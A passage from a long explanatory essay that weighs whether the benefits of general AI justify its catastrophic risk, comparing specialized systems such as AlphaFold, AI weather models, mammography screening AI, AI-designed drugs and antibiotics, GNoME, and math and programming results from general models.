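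Erdil and Barnett's figures may understate the importance of research. They acknowledge that new technologies are essential for long-run growth. Without inventions, companies would eventually be buying more of the same machines and gaining less from each, so research arguably deserves some of the credit that Erdil and Barnett give to equipment. They partly answer this objection by calculating that even if R&D explained all of total factor productivity, extra R&D spending would have only about half the effect of extra labour. But that estimate comes from a period when people did the research, and it may not hold if AI multiplies the number of researchers.

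Economic value is also a poor measure of what a cure is worth. A cheap pill that saves a child's life may add little to a country's output, while software that helps companies place more advertisements may add a lot. The argument is therefore much stronger as a forecast of where AI companies will earn money than as an account of which benefits matter most. Erdil also has a commercial interest in broad automation, since he later co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, according to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

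### Whether cheaper work can justify a catastrophic risk

A critic of general AI could accept every number in the Epoch article and still reject the conclusion, because a purpose has to be important enough to justify the danger. If a company exposes people to a small risk of death, a chance of curing cancer is at least a serious reason, but reducing what companies pay to process invoices is not, even if the savings are worth more money than the cure.

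In legal terms, this reply belongs to the balancing stage. General AI might pass the necessity test, because specialized AI could not make office work cheaper to the same degree, but a court would still have to ask whether cheaper office work was worth a risk of catastrophe. Developers who defend general AI by pointing to growth can therefore answer the objection that specialized AI would be enough, but they can no longer use the cures to justify the risk.

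The share of general AI's benefits that specialized AI would deliver depends on how much importance people give to each benefit. For example, suppose general AI would produce 100 units of economic value, 20 from research and 80 from cheaper work, and specialized AI would produce only the 20 from research. If every unit counts equally, specialized AI delivers 20% of the benefit. If a unit of cheaper work counts only a quarter as much as a unit of research, the total is 40 and specialized AI delivers half of it. If cheaper work doesn't count at all when human survival is at stake, specialized AI delivers all of the benefit.

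Counting this benefit as zero seems too harsh, because growth does more than reduce office costs. Amodei notes that income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. Growth that closed this gap would pay for food, clean water and clinics, and would save many lives, which is as serious a purpose as curing disease. But automating work in rich countries will not close the gap unless the gains reach poor people, which is one of the things Amodei is less confident about.

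Societies also accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. They allow people to drive, for example, even though car accidents kill many pedestrians. So ordinary economic benefits can sometimes justify a risk to life. But a country that decides its roads are too dangerous can lower the speed limit, whereas nobody could correct a decision that had led to human extinction.

Automating labour has downsides even without a catastrophe. Longport also reports Amodei's prediction that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman lays out his company's vision* (Amir, 2026) quotes the June plan: "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want". If the developers don't want complete automation, they can't count all of its economic value as a benefit.

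### Why "build AGI" cannot be the purpose

If the purpose is to build AGI, no safer alternative can achieve it, because only building AGI would. This would be true whether AGI had a 1% or a 90% chance of killing everyone, and even if specialized AI had cured every known disease. The town in the earlier example could defend any road closure in the same way, by saying that its purpose was to close the road. If purposes can be defined this way, every measure passes the test, so the test can't distinguish justified measures from unjustified ones.

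Developers do not treat AGI as worth having whatever the risk. In a post on 30 November 2026, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control over the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Hassabis described AI as a tool and told Mint that what people can do with it is "even more fascinating" than building it.

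Some purposes require AGI without mentioning it. According to NDTV Profit's *A Genie That Can Grant Any Wish*, Altman said in July 2026 that OpenAI was close to creating "a genie that can grant any wish". No specialized system can grant *any* wish, so this purpose also rules out the alternative. So does "solve everything else", if it means literally everything.

Altman could reply, with good reason, that breadth is valuable because nobody knows in advance what people will wish for. The inventors of the computer did not foresee most of its uses, and a world with only single-purpose calculating machines would have missed them. Helping people with whatever they need is a real purpose, and it requires some generality. But existing general-purpose models already do this to a large extent, so Altman's reply is a better argument for keeping chatbots than for building AGI. A developer who believes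 that people will want something only AGI can provide should say what it is, so that critics can look for a safer way to provide it.

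## What specialized systems have achieved, and how

People who hope to cure diseases without general AI usually have more systems like AlphaFold in mind. Biologists have used AlphaFold since 2021, and economists have begun to measure what difference it has made.

### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

Proteins do much of the work in living cells, and their function depends largely on their shape. Each protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional form. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but working out the shape takes months or years in a laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, put the cost at around $100,000 or more per protein. When AlphaFold arrived, scientists had sequences for hundreds of millions of proteins but knew the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of them.

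AlphaFold 2 is the version that solved this problem, and Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe it in detail in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. A user gives it the amino-acid sequence of one protein. Standard search programs then look through databases for related proteins, many from other species, and line up their sequences so that matching positions form columns. AlphaFold can also use the known structure of a similar protein, but it often doesn't need one.

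The related sequences help because they contain evidence of which amino acids touch in the folded protein. Two amino acids can be far apart on the chain but touch when the protein folds. If a mutation makes one of them bigger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years the two positions tend to change together, so a program that finds this pattern across many species can predict that they touch.

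AlphaFold stores its intermediate results in two tables. One represents the related sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Each of the network's 48 blocks uses the sequences to improve the pairs and the pairs to improve the sequence representation. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so each block also uses two sides of each triangle to correct the third. The designers built this geometry into the network, which left less for it to learn from examples.

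The last part of the network turns the tables into a structure. It treats every amino acid as a loose piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and then shifts and rotates them into place. The whole network runs four times, and each run after the first starts from the previous answer. Jumper and colleagues looked at the intermediate structures and found that one easy protein took the right shape within the first few blocks, while a difficult one from the virus that causes COVID-19 kept changing almost until the end.

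AlphaFold predicts the position of every atom in a protein except the hydrogens, and gives each amino acid a confidence score that estimates how accurate that part of the structure is. Across 10,795 protein chains, the score's correlation with the true accuracy was 0.76. A biologist can therefore use it to judge which parts to trust, although some confident predictions will still be wrong.

Jumper and colleagues trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory results, and scored it by how far each predicted atom was from its true position. They also made it fill in amino acids they had hidden in the related sequences, much as developers train some language models to fill in missing words. The main training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, a tiny fraction of the computing a leading chatbot needs.

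### Accuracy and later versions

AlphaFold 2 became famous through the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released, so no team can train on the answers. On 87 protein domains, AlphaFold's median error along the backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold was typically off by less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. On 3,144 protein chains that laboratories released later, its median error was 1.46 ångströms. These error figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each protein.

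Jumper and colleagues also reported that accuracy fell sharply when the search found fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that AlphaFold did much worse on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other kinds of protein.

Google DeepMind dealt with part of the second weakness in 2021 with AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts how several proteins fit together. AlphaFold 3, which it released with Isomorphic Labs in 2024, also covers DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. That makes it more useful for designing drugs, most of which work by attaching to a protein. These systems are still specialized, although the small set of tasks they cover has grown.

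### Whether AlphaFold changed research

Many biologists use AlphaFold. According to Google DeepMind (2025), more than 35,000 papers cite it and more than 200,000 include elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. The second figure is nearly six times the first, so it presumably rests on a loose definition of use. Anyone can look up AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins in a free database.

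Google DeepMind also cites an Innovation Growth Lab analysis of 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures, which found that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new laboratory structures. But the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) describes its results as associations. Well-funded and ambitious laboratories may have adopted AlphaFold sooner, and they might have submitted more structures anyway.

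Hill and Stein found a better way to isolate AlphaFold's effect. They used a curated list of about 570,000 proteins, only 8% of which had a laboratory structure before AlphaFold. The predictions added little for those proteins but provided a first structure for the other 92%. After 2021, basic research on the 92% rose by 15 to 40% compared with research on the 8%, as would be expected if a lack of structures had been holding research back. The new papers were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold.

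This is the best evidence that a specialized system sped up some science, but the increase is relative. If a biologist writes a paper on a neglected protein instead of a familiar one, the gap between the groups changes by two papers while the total amount of research stays the same. Hill and Stein describe a shift in research towards less-studied proteins.

Hill and Stein then made the same comparison for drug research. One of the first steps in finding a drug is to test whether small molecules bind to a protein, and a public database records many such tests. In the three years after AlphaFold's release, they saw no increase in tests on the newly covered proteins. The results are noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, so the study may have missed some effect. It is also a working paper that has not gone through peer review. Still, if AlphaFold had quickly opened up thousands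 of new drug targets, one would expect to see more of these tests.

Hill and Stein found that scientists solve about as many protein structures by experiment as they did before AlphaFold, although many people expected it to make this laboratory work unnecessary. Scientists use AlphaFold's prediction as a first draft, which makes the laboratory data easier to interpret. They may still run experiments because the predictions are not yet reliable enough to stand alone, or because tenured experts like to keep doing what they trained for.

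Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold leads scientists towards unfamiliar proteins or back to familiar ones. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, studied 530,495 proteins and compared those that AlphaFold predicts well with those it doesn't. For proteins that AlphaFold covers fully, new laboratory structures rose by 41%, and follow-up structures of already studied proteins rose by 64%. They conclude that AlphaFold led to more experiments but steered them towards existing knowledge. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from 245,396 laboratory structures. The study of novel proteins had been declining for years, and the decline stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out, mostly among studies that cite it.

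Both could be true, because a long decline can stop even if most of the extra work goes to familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans's comparison is somewhat stronger evidence about AlphaFold's own effect, since many other things in biology changed after 2021. Neither result provides much evidence about patients.

### Weather forecasts

Specialized systems are further along in weather forecasting, where the public already benefits from them. Conventional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. GraphCast, which Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in the journal *Science* in 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records instead. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this step until the forecast reaches ten days.

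Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with the leading physics-based forecast on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast did better on about 90% of them. It also produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which provides forecasts to national weather services, put its own AI model into daily operation alongside its physics-based one. The centre said the AI model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In July 2025 it added a version that makes many forecasts at once to show the range of likely weather.

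These forecasts use no chatbot or other general-purpose model, but the AI models that produce them still depend on conventional physics. They learned from weather records that the European centre had reconstructed by combining old observations with a physics-based model, and the centre's AI model starts each forecast from a physics-based estimate of the current weather. The centre also runs its physics-based model alongside the AI model, partly because the physics-based model shows finer local detail. Nobody knows how many lives the extra accuracy saves, but earlier cyclone warnings are clearly useful.

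### Breast-cancer screening

Mammography offers the best evidence from a randomized trial. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely reduce this work. At least one radiologist read every image, and a specialized system's risk score determined whether a second did too. The system also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. According to The ASCO Post, its makers had trained, validated and tested it on more than 200,000 mammography scans.

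Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the usual two readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results. The researchers mainly looked at interval cancers, which doctors find in the period after a clear screening result. These tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme has few of them.

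There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Lund University's press release, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, presents this as 12% fewer, or 82 cancers compared with 93. But such a small difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The trial still succeeded because its designers had set a more modest standard. AI would count as no worse than two readers if the data ruled out an increase of 20% or more, and 18% is just inside that limit. This resembles the moderate reading of the necessity test, except that the researchers chose a number before they saw the results. Choosing 20% was still a value judgment that saving radiologists a lot of time is worth the risk that a few more women have a missed cancer.

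In the MASAI breast cancer trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual method, without raising more false alarms. Earlier reports from the trial showed that AI screening detected 29% more cancers and cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. Any screening programme can find tumours that would never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers found with AI were invasive, which is somewhat reassuring, but AI also found more tumours that had not grown into surrounding tissue, and some of those might never have become dangerous. The trial measured detection, so it is not yet known whether AI screening will reduce deaths.

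Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in mammography screening, according to Lund University. Specialized AI is therefore already providing a medical benefit without a general-purpose model.

### A drug for scarred lungs

Rentosertib has advanced further than most drugs designed with AI. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills patients within a few years. The 2026 review *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* lists three approved drugs, all of which slow the disease but do not reverse it.

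*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) explains how Insilico Medicine found the drug. One AI platform, PandaOmics, ranked possible targets, which are proteins that a drug might act on. It used data from patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from scientific papers, grant applications and clinical trials. TNIK ranked first within the class of proteins the team had chosen to search. Researchers had linked it to processes that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

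A second platform, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose structure other scientists had already solved by experiment. The team made and tested some of these molecules. The early ones bound well to TNIK, but liver samples broke them down too fast and they barely dissolved, so the team had to improve them. The work took about 18 months, from the search for a target to a candidate ready for the next stage of testing.

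In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for twelve weeks, mainly to check its safety. Between 72% and 83% of the patients on the drug had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo. The most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea.

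The result that attracted attention was a change in how much air patients could force out of their lungs, which rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in the 17 on the placebo. The difference is about 119 ml, but the groups are so small that the true value is very uncertain. If we treat them as independent samples and combine their published confidence intervals, it could be from about 11 ml in favour of the placebo to about 248 ml in favour of the drug. The highest dose also had the best result of the three doses tested, and testing three doses makes it more likely that one will look good by luck.

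In July 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a larger, phase III trial that should settle the matter. It is due to give 320 patients rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. Until the results are in, the drug is a promising candidate, and people outside trials do not benefit from it.

The drug is also not purely a success for specialized AI. Ren and colleagues say that PandaOmics's several AI engines include generative pretrained transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. The scores they cite for TNIK's first place come mostly from gene activity and protein interactions, so the language model may have mattered little. But rentosertib doesn't prove that language models are unnecessary for finding drugs.

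### Antibiotics designed by AI

Drug-resistant bacteria contribute to nearly 5 million deaths a year, and most new antibiotics are variants of old ones. A team led by James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used AI to design antibiotics unlike existing ones, according to MIT News' *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria*.

For gonorrhoea, the team started with about 45 million small chemical fragments. It had trained models to predict which molecules kill the bacterium, and used them to narrow the fragments to about 4 million. Removing those that looked toxic or too similar to existing antibiotics left about 1 million, and further tests led the team to one promising fragment. Two generative programs then built about 7 million larger molecules around it. One adds, removes or swaps groups of atoms, and the other had learned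 from more than a million known molecules how chemists extend fragments.

The prediction models selected about 1,000 of these designs, and the team asked chemical suppliers whether they could make 80 of them. The suppliers could make only two. One of these, NG1, killed the bacteria in a dish and worked in mice with drug-resistant gonorrhoea.

The team had an easier time with MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant form of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. It let the programs design molecules freely, and they produced more than 29 million. The team kept about 90 of these and managed to make and test 22. Six worked well in a dish, and the best, DN1, cleared a skin infection in mice.

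General-purpose models had no part in the design work that MIT describes. The programs sifted tens of millions of molecules that had never existed, which no chemist could do. But no patient has received NG1 or DN1, and the non-profit Phare Bio is still altering both compounds to make them suitable for further testing. Its chief executive, Akhila Kosaraju, writes in an article for the antibiotic research partnership GARDP (2026) that only one or two in 10,000 early compounds become approved drugs, and that even a compound that reaches human trials has about a one in ten chance of approval.

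A different kind of AI-designed treatment may have got further. Rao (2026), in *Scientists have deployed an AI-designed virus*, reports that a patient has received a bacteria-killing virus that the company Radical Numerics designed with AI, but one patient is too few to show whether it works.

### The dispute over GNoME's materials

In 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced what looked like an even bigger success than AlphaFold. Their system, GNoME, searched for new crystals that might be useful in batteries or computer chips. It proposed candidates, many by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network then estimated each candidate's energy, because crystals with low energy are less likely to break down. The team checked the best candidates with standard physics calculations and used the results to retrain the network.

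GNoME predicted 2.2 million crystal structures that appeared stable compared with previously known materials, and the team identified about 381,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that the system can recognize crystals that can exist.

The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials* and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of the predictions were minor variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that no manufacturer would want. They also objected to the word "materials", because they reserve it for compounds that have been shown to have a use.

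In 2023, researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 new compounds, chosen with the help of computed predictions, including some from Google DeepMind. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed the data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Part of the problem was that the software used to interpret the X-ray measurements had made mistakes that an experienced chemist would probably have caught.

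Even if the critics are right, a chemist looking for a battery material could reasonably start with GNoME's list. It is fair to call GNoME a success at predicting which crystals would be stable according to a calculation. But its score did not measure whether anyone could make those crystals or would have a reason to, so it is not fair to count them as hundreds of thousands of discoveries.

### The conditions for success

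These systems succeeded to very different degrees, and much of the difference comes from how closely the score matched the benefit that people wanted.

| System | What it learned from | What developers could score | What the score left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Laboratory structures and related sequences | Distance from the true atom positions | Which proteins matter in a disease |
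| AI weather models | Decades of weather records | Match with the weather that followed | Very little, since people want the forecast itself |
| Mammography AI | Over 200,000 scans | Whether it spotted the cancers | Whether fewer women die |
| Rentosertib's platforms | Tissue data, protein interactions, scientific text | Promise of the target and fit of the molecule | Whether patients get better |
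| Antibiotic models | Molecules with known effects on bacteria | Whether a molecule kills bacteria | Safety and behaviour in the body |
| GNoME | Calculated energies of crystals | Calculated stability | Whether anyone can make or use the crystal |

The systems that people already use routinely, for weather forecasting and mammography, are scored on measures close to the benefit people want from them. AlphaFold's score is very close to what a structural biologist wants but far from what a patient wants. This is consistent with Hill and Stein's finding of more basic research but no visible increase in drug testing.

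Large and carefully checked datasets matter as much as the score. Jumper and colleagues tested this by removing two of AlphaFold's databases of related sequences. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and most of the loss came from a few proteins that AlphaFold predicted very badly.

Such datasets can be very expensive. The Protein Data Bank holds about 130,000 unique structures from some fifty years of work. Hill and Stein roughly estimate that each costs $100,000 to produce, which puts the total at about $13 billion. AlphaFold's inventors got this data for free, along with a contest that had provided fair tests since the 1990s. Developers who want to build a similar system for another field may have to pay for the data first.

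Kosaraju says that data is scarce for many of the properties a good antibiotic needs, such as low toxicity and suitable metabolism. A model cannot reliably filter out toxic molecules unless enough molecules have been tested for toxicity. Phare Bio has won up to $27 million from ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research. According to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Phare Bio Awarded Up To $27M from ARPA-H*, the money will help produce millions of new data points on such properties. If this works, it will support the argument that drug discovery often needs better data rather than a more general AI.

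Developers also need to find out quickly whether the system was right. They can check a weather forecast within days, and tests on bacteria in a dish are also fast. Measuring a drug's effect on patients takes years, for reasons that have little to do with AI. As a partial substitute, Insilico's researchers trained their models only on data from before a certain date, then checked whether the models picked targets that drug companies later became interested in. This check is fast, but it measures how well a model predicts which targets the industry will pursue, and many of those may turn out to be useless.

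Even where all three conditions hold, a specialized system does only the job somebody has set for it. AlphaFold doesn't choose which protein to attack, and it can't show that a drug is safe. Anirban Mahapatra, a microbiologist who writes for the Hindustan Times, gives the example of KRAS, a protein that drives some cancers when it is faulty. Scientists knew it was a good target, but its surface was so smooth that drugs had almost nowhere to attach. The first drug aimed directly at it won approval in 2021, nearly forty years after they identified the target. Mahapatra thinks AI might have found a hidden pocket sooner, but the drug would still have needed chemistry, experiments and trials.

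Alzheimer's disease is harder, because scientists don't agree on what drugs should target. For decades many blamed amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brain. Newer drugs can clear it, but they slow patients' decline only modestly. A specialized system that designed drugs to remove amyloid could get an excellent score and still do patients little good. Researchers would have to find out what causes the disease before they could design a better score.

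## Specialized and general systems compared on the same tasks

Researchers sometimes give a general-purpose model and a specialized system the same task, since general-purpose models can attempt some of the jobs that specialized systems do. If the specialized system does better, nobody needs the general one for that job. If the general one does better, the claim that specialized AI is equally effective, read strictly, is false for that job, at least for now.

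Few of these comparisons are fair, because the systems usually differ in age, data, computing power and tools as well as in generality.

The word "specialized" also covers very different systems. AlphaFold predicts protein structures and can't hold a conversation. But *LiveProteinBench* (2025), a test of how well AI handles protein science, also applies the label "domain-specific" to several language models, typically trained on papers, patents and databases in biology, chemistry and medicine. It is much easier for a general model to beat one of these language models than to beat AlphaFold at predicting protein structures.

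### Mathematics

Specialized systems had the early lead in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and an improved version of AlphaGeometry on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six hard problems for high-school students. In AlphaGeometry, which handles only geometry, a language model suggests extra points or lines to draw, and a rule-based program works out what follows from them. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It learned by attempting huge numbers of problems and reinforcing the proofs that passed.

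Together they solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on a single problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

In 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which is gold-medal level. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* says that three OpenAI researchers spent two months on the final push, using training methods meant to improve reasoning in many subjects. Sequoia is an investor in OpenAI and therefore a friendly source. An OpenAI insider quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog says OpenAI's model "thinks for hours", while the company's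 earlier o1 model took seconds.

The two years had different problems, and the companies did not match the computing power, so the comparison was not controlled. The results also differed by only one problem. Still, the general models did more of the work themselves, because they needed no translator or separate geometry program.

General models have since moved far beyond olympiad problems. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very difficult math problems, and Tier 4 is the hardest group. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had corrected the problems in between and cut them from 50 to 43, but that can't explain a rise of this size. FrontierMath provides little evidence about specialized systems, because it requires a final answer,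 which doesn't suit a system built to prove statements already written in Lean.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Companies claim that their models solve problems no human has solved. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of Astra. The company estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its prices for another model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances in mathematics.

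Such announcements warrant some caution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, corrected him, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published.

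On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model produced results that OpenAI judged significant on about 9% of the problems. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

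As of early October, no one had independently verified the manuscripts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the results as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians, but International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed them.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and adds that OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct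 or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean version.

Some of the papers are also nearly impossible to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a colleague of the mathematician who wrote it. The colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

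A Lean proof can still leave questions about the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came with a Lean proof, but Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

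OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One would disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the group checking it includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, but its members stress that taking part does not certify the result. Another is a 1,147-page proof about the mathematics behind particle physics, which OpenAI has kept private while five physicists examine it.

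Even if these doubts are justified for most of the results, specialized systems don't regain their lead. If only a tenth of the 372 families hold up, a language model will still have proved dozens of new theorems, whereas AlphaProof became famous for solving contest problems whose answers people already knew.

The model's generality is less certain. OpenAI has not named it or described its training, which may have concentrated on mathematics. In remarks to Scientific American that Engadget quotes, Sutherland said people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems from one prompt as unverified until others can repeat the work.

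### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a better-controlled comparison, in programming. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), high-school students write programs that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model tuned for the event. It later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer and more general model.

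Engineers designed much of o1-ioi's strategy by hand. They divided each problem into its subtasks, had the model write 10,000 programs for each subtask, clustered the programs, and used a complicated procedure to choose which to submit. For o3, they collected 1,000 programs per problem and chose among them by a simpler method. Both models were limited to 50 submissions per problem. o3, the general model, scored higher than the tuned o1-ioi and passed the gold medal threshold. OpenAI's researchers noticed that o3 had learned to do part of what the hand-designed strategy did.

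o3 and o1-ioi faced the same problems under the same submission limit, and o3 won with far fewer attempts. But o3 was newer and had more training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and developers reward its successes. It may also have used more computing per attempt. Because o1-ioi was itself a general-purpose model with extra training, the result shows that better general training beat hand-made tactics, but not how o3 would compare with a system built only for programming on the same budget.

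Researchers still specialize models for particular tasks. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a language model that researchers trained on a large collection of contest problems, then adapted for the 2026 IOI and tested live there. A general model's lead over a tuned one may not last, because developers can tune the next general model.

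### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that this kind of result is typical. Researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a subject into an AI system, which helps at first. But as computing gets cheaper, a simpler method that can use more of it eventually overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton thought that two methods, search and learning, benefit from extra computing almost without limit.

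Rich Sutton used chess as an example in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Many researchers had tried to teach computers how strong human players think, and were disappointed in 1997 when a machine beat the world champion mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. Sutton described similar results in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's bitter lesson is about general *methods*, meaning techniques that work on many subjects, and a general method can produce a system that does only one thing. Most of Sutton's own examples, including the chess machine, are such systems. The lesson therefore does not by itself imply that general AI will replace specialized AI, though people sometimes cite it as a reason to expect this.

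AlphaProof learned by trial and error, much as Google DeepMind's earlier game-playing programs did, but it only does mathematics. AlphaFold 3 dropped much of the geometry that designers had built into AlphaFold 2 and relied more on learning, as Sutton would predict, but it is still a specialized system. Biohub's *Introducing a world model of protein biology* presents ESMC, one of a family of models that apply language-modelling methods to protein sequences. So Sutton's lesson counts against hand-written rules, many of which specialized systems can do without.

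A separate argument favours general systems. A company can spread the cost of one very large model over millions of customers, so it can afford far more computing than anybody would spend on a model for a single task. Skills may also transfer, as when practice at mathematics makes a model better at programming. If so, general systems will tend to outperform specialized ones, mostly because they get more money and more varied practice. But a government or a foundation could provide that money for specialized systems.

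### Medical questions

The evidence from medicine is mixed. *HIVMedQA* (2025) compared general language models with models trained further on medical text, using questions about treating HIV. The medical models did not do better, except for MedGemma, which often came second. A likely reason is that training on a narrow set of documents made the medical models worse at handling ambiguous cases, and that some had never learned to reason through complicated ones. Larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones, so size alone does not explain the general models' success.

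*Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier research that medical models have done well on several kinds of task, but that there is no conclusive evidence that they consistently beat general ones in everyday clinical practice.

OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers doctors' questions with references to the medical literature, has done better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions from patient care. They rated OpenEvidence higher for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, completeness and how easily a reader could verify the answer. It also did better in a separate analysis that accounted for the length of the answers. However, some of the experts already used OpenEvidence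 and may have preferred a style they knew.

Another study found instead that general-purpose models outperform specialized clinical tools on medical benchmarks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites that study, along with a reply arguing that its limited benchmarks restrict what can be concluded from it. Both findings may be right. A benchmark question usually includes all the relevant facts and has a known answer, which suits a model that reasons well. A doctor also wants to know where the answer came from, and a service built around medical references has an advantage there.

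None of these studies measured whether patients got better. They also compared language-based products with one another, and OpenEvidence is more like a chatbot than like the mammography system in the Swedish trial. Its success is evidence that a product with a narrow purpose can outperform a general chatbot, but not that medicine can do without language models.

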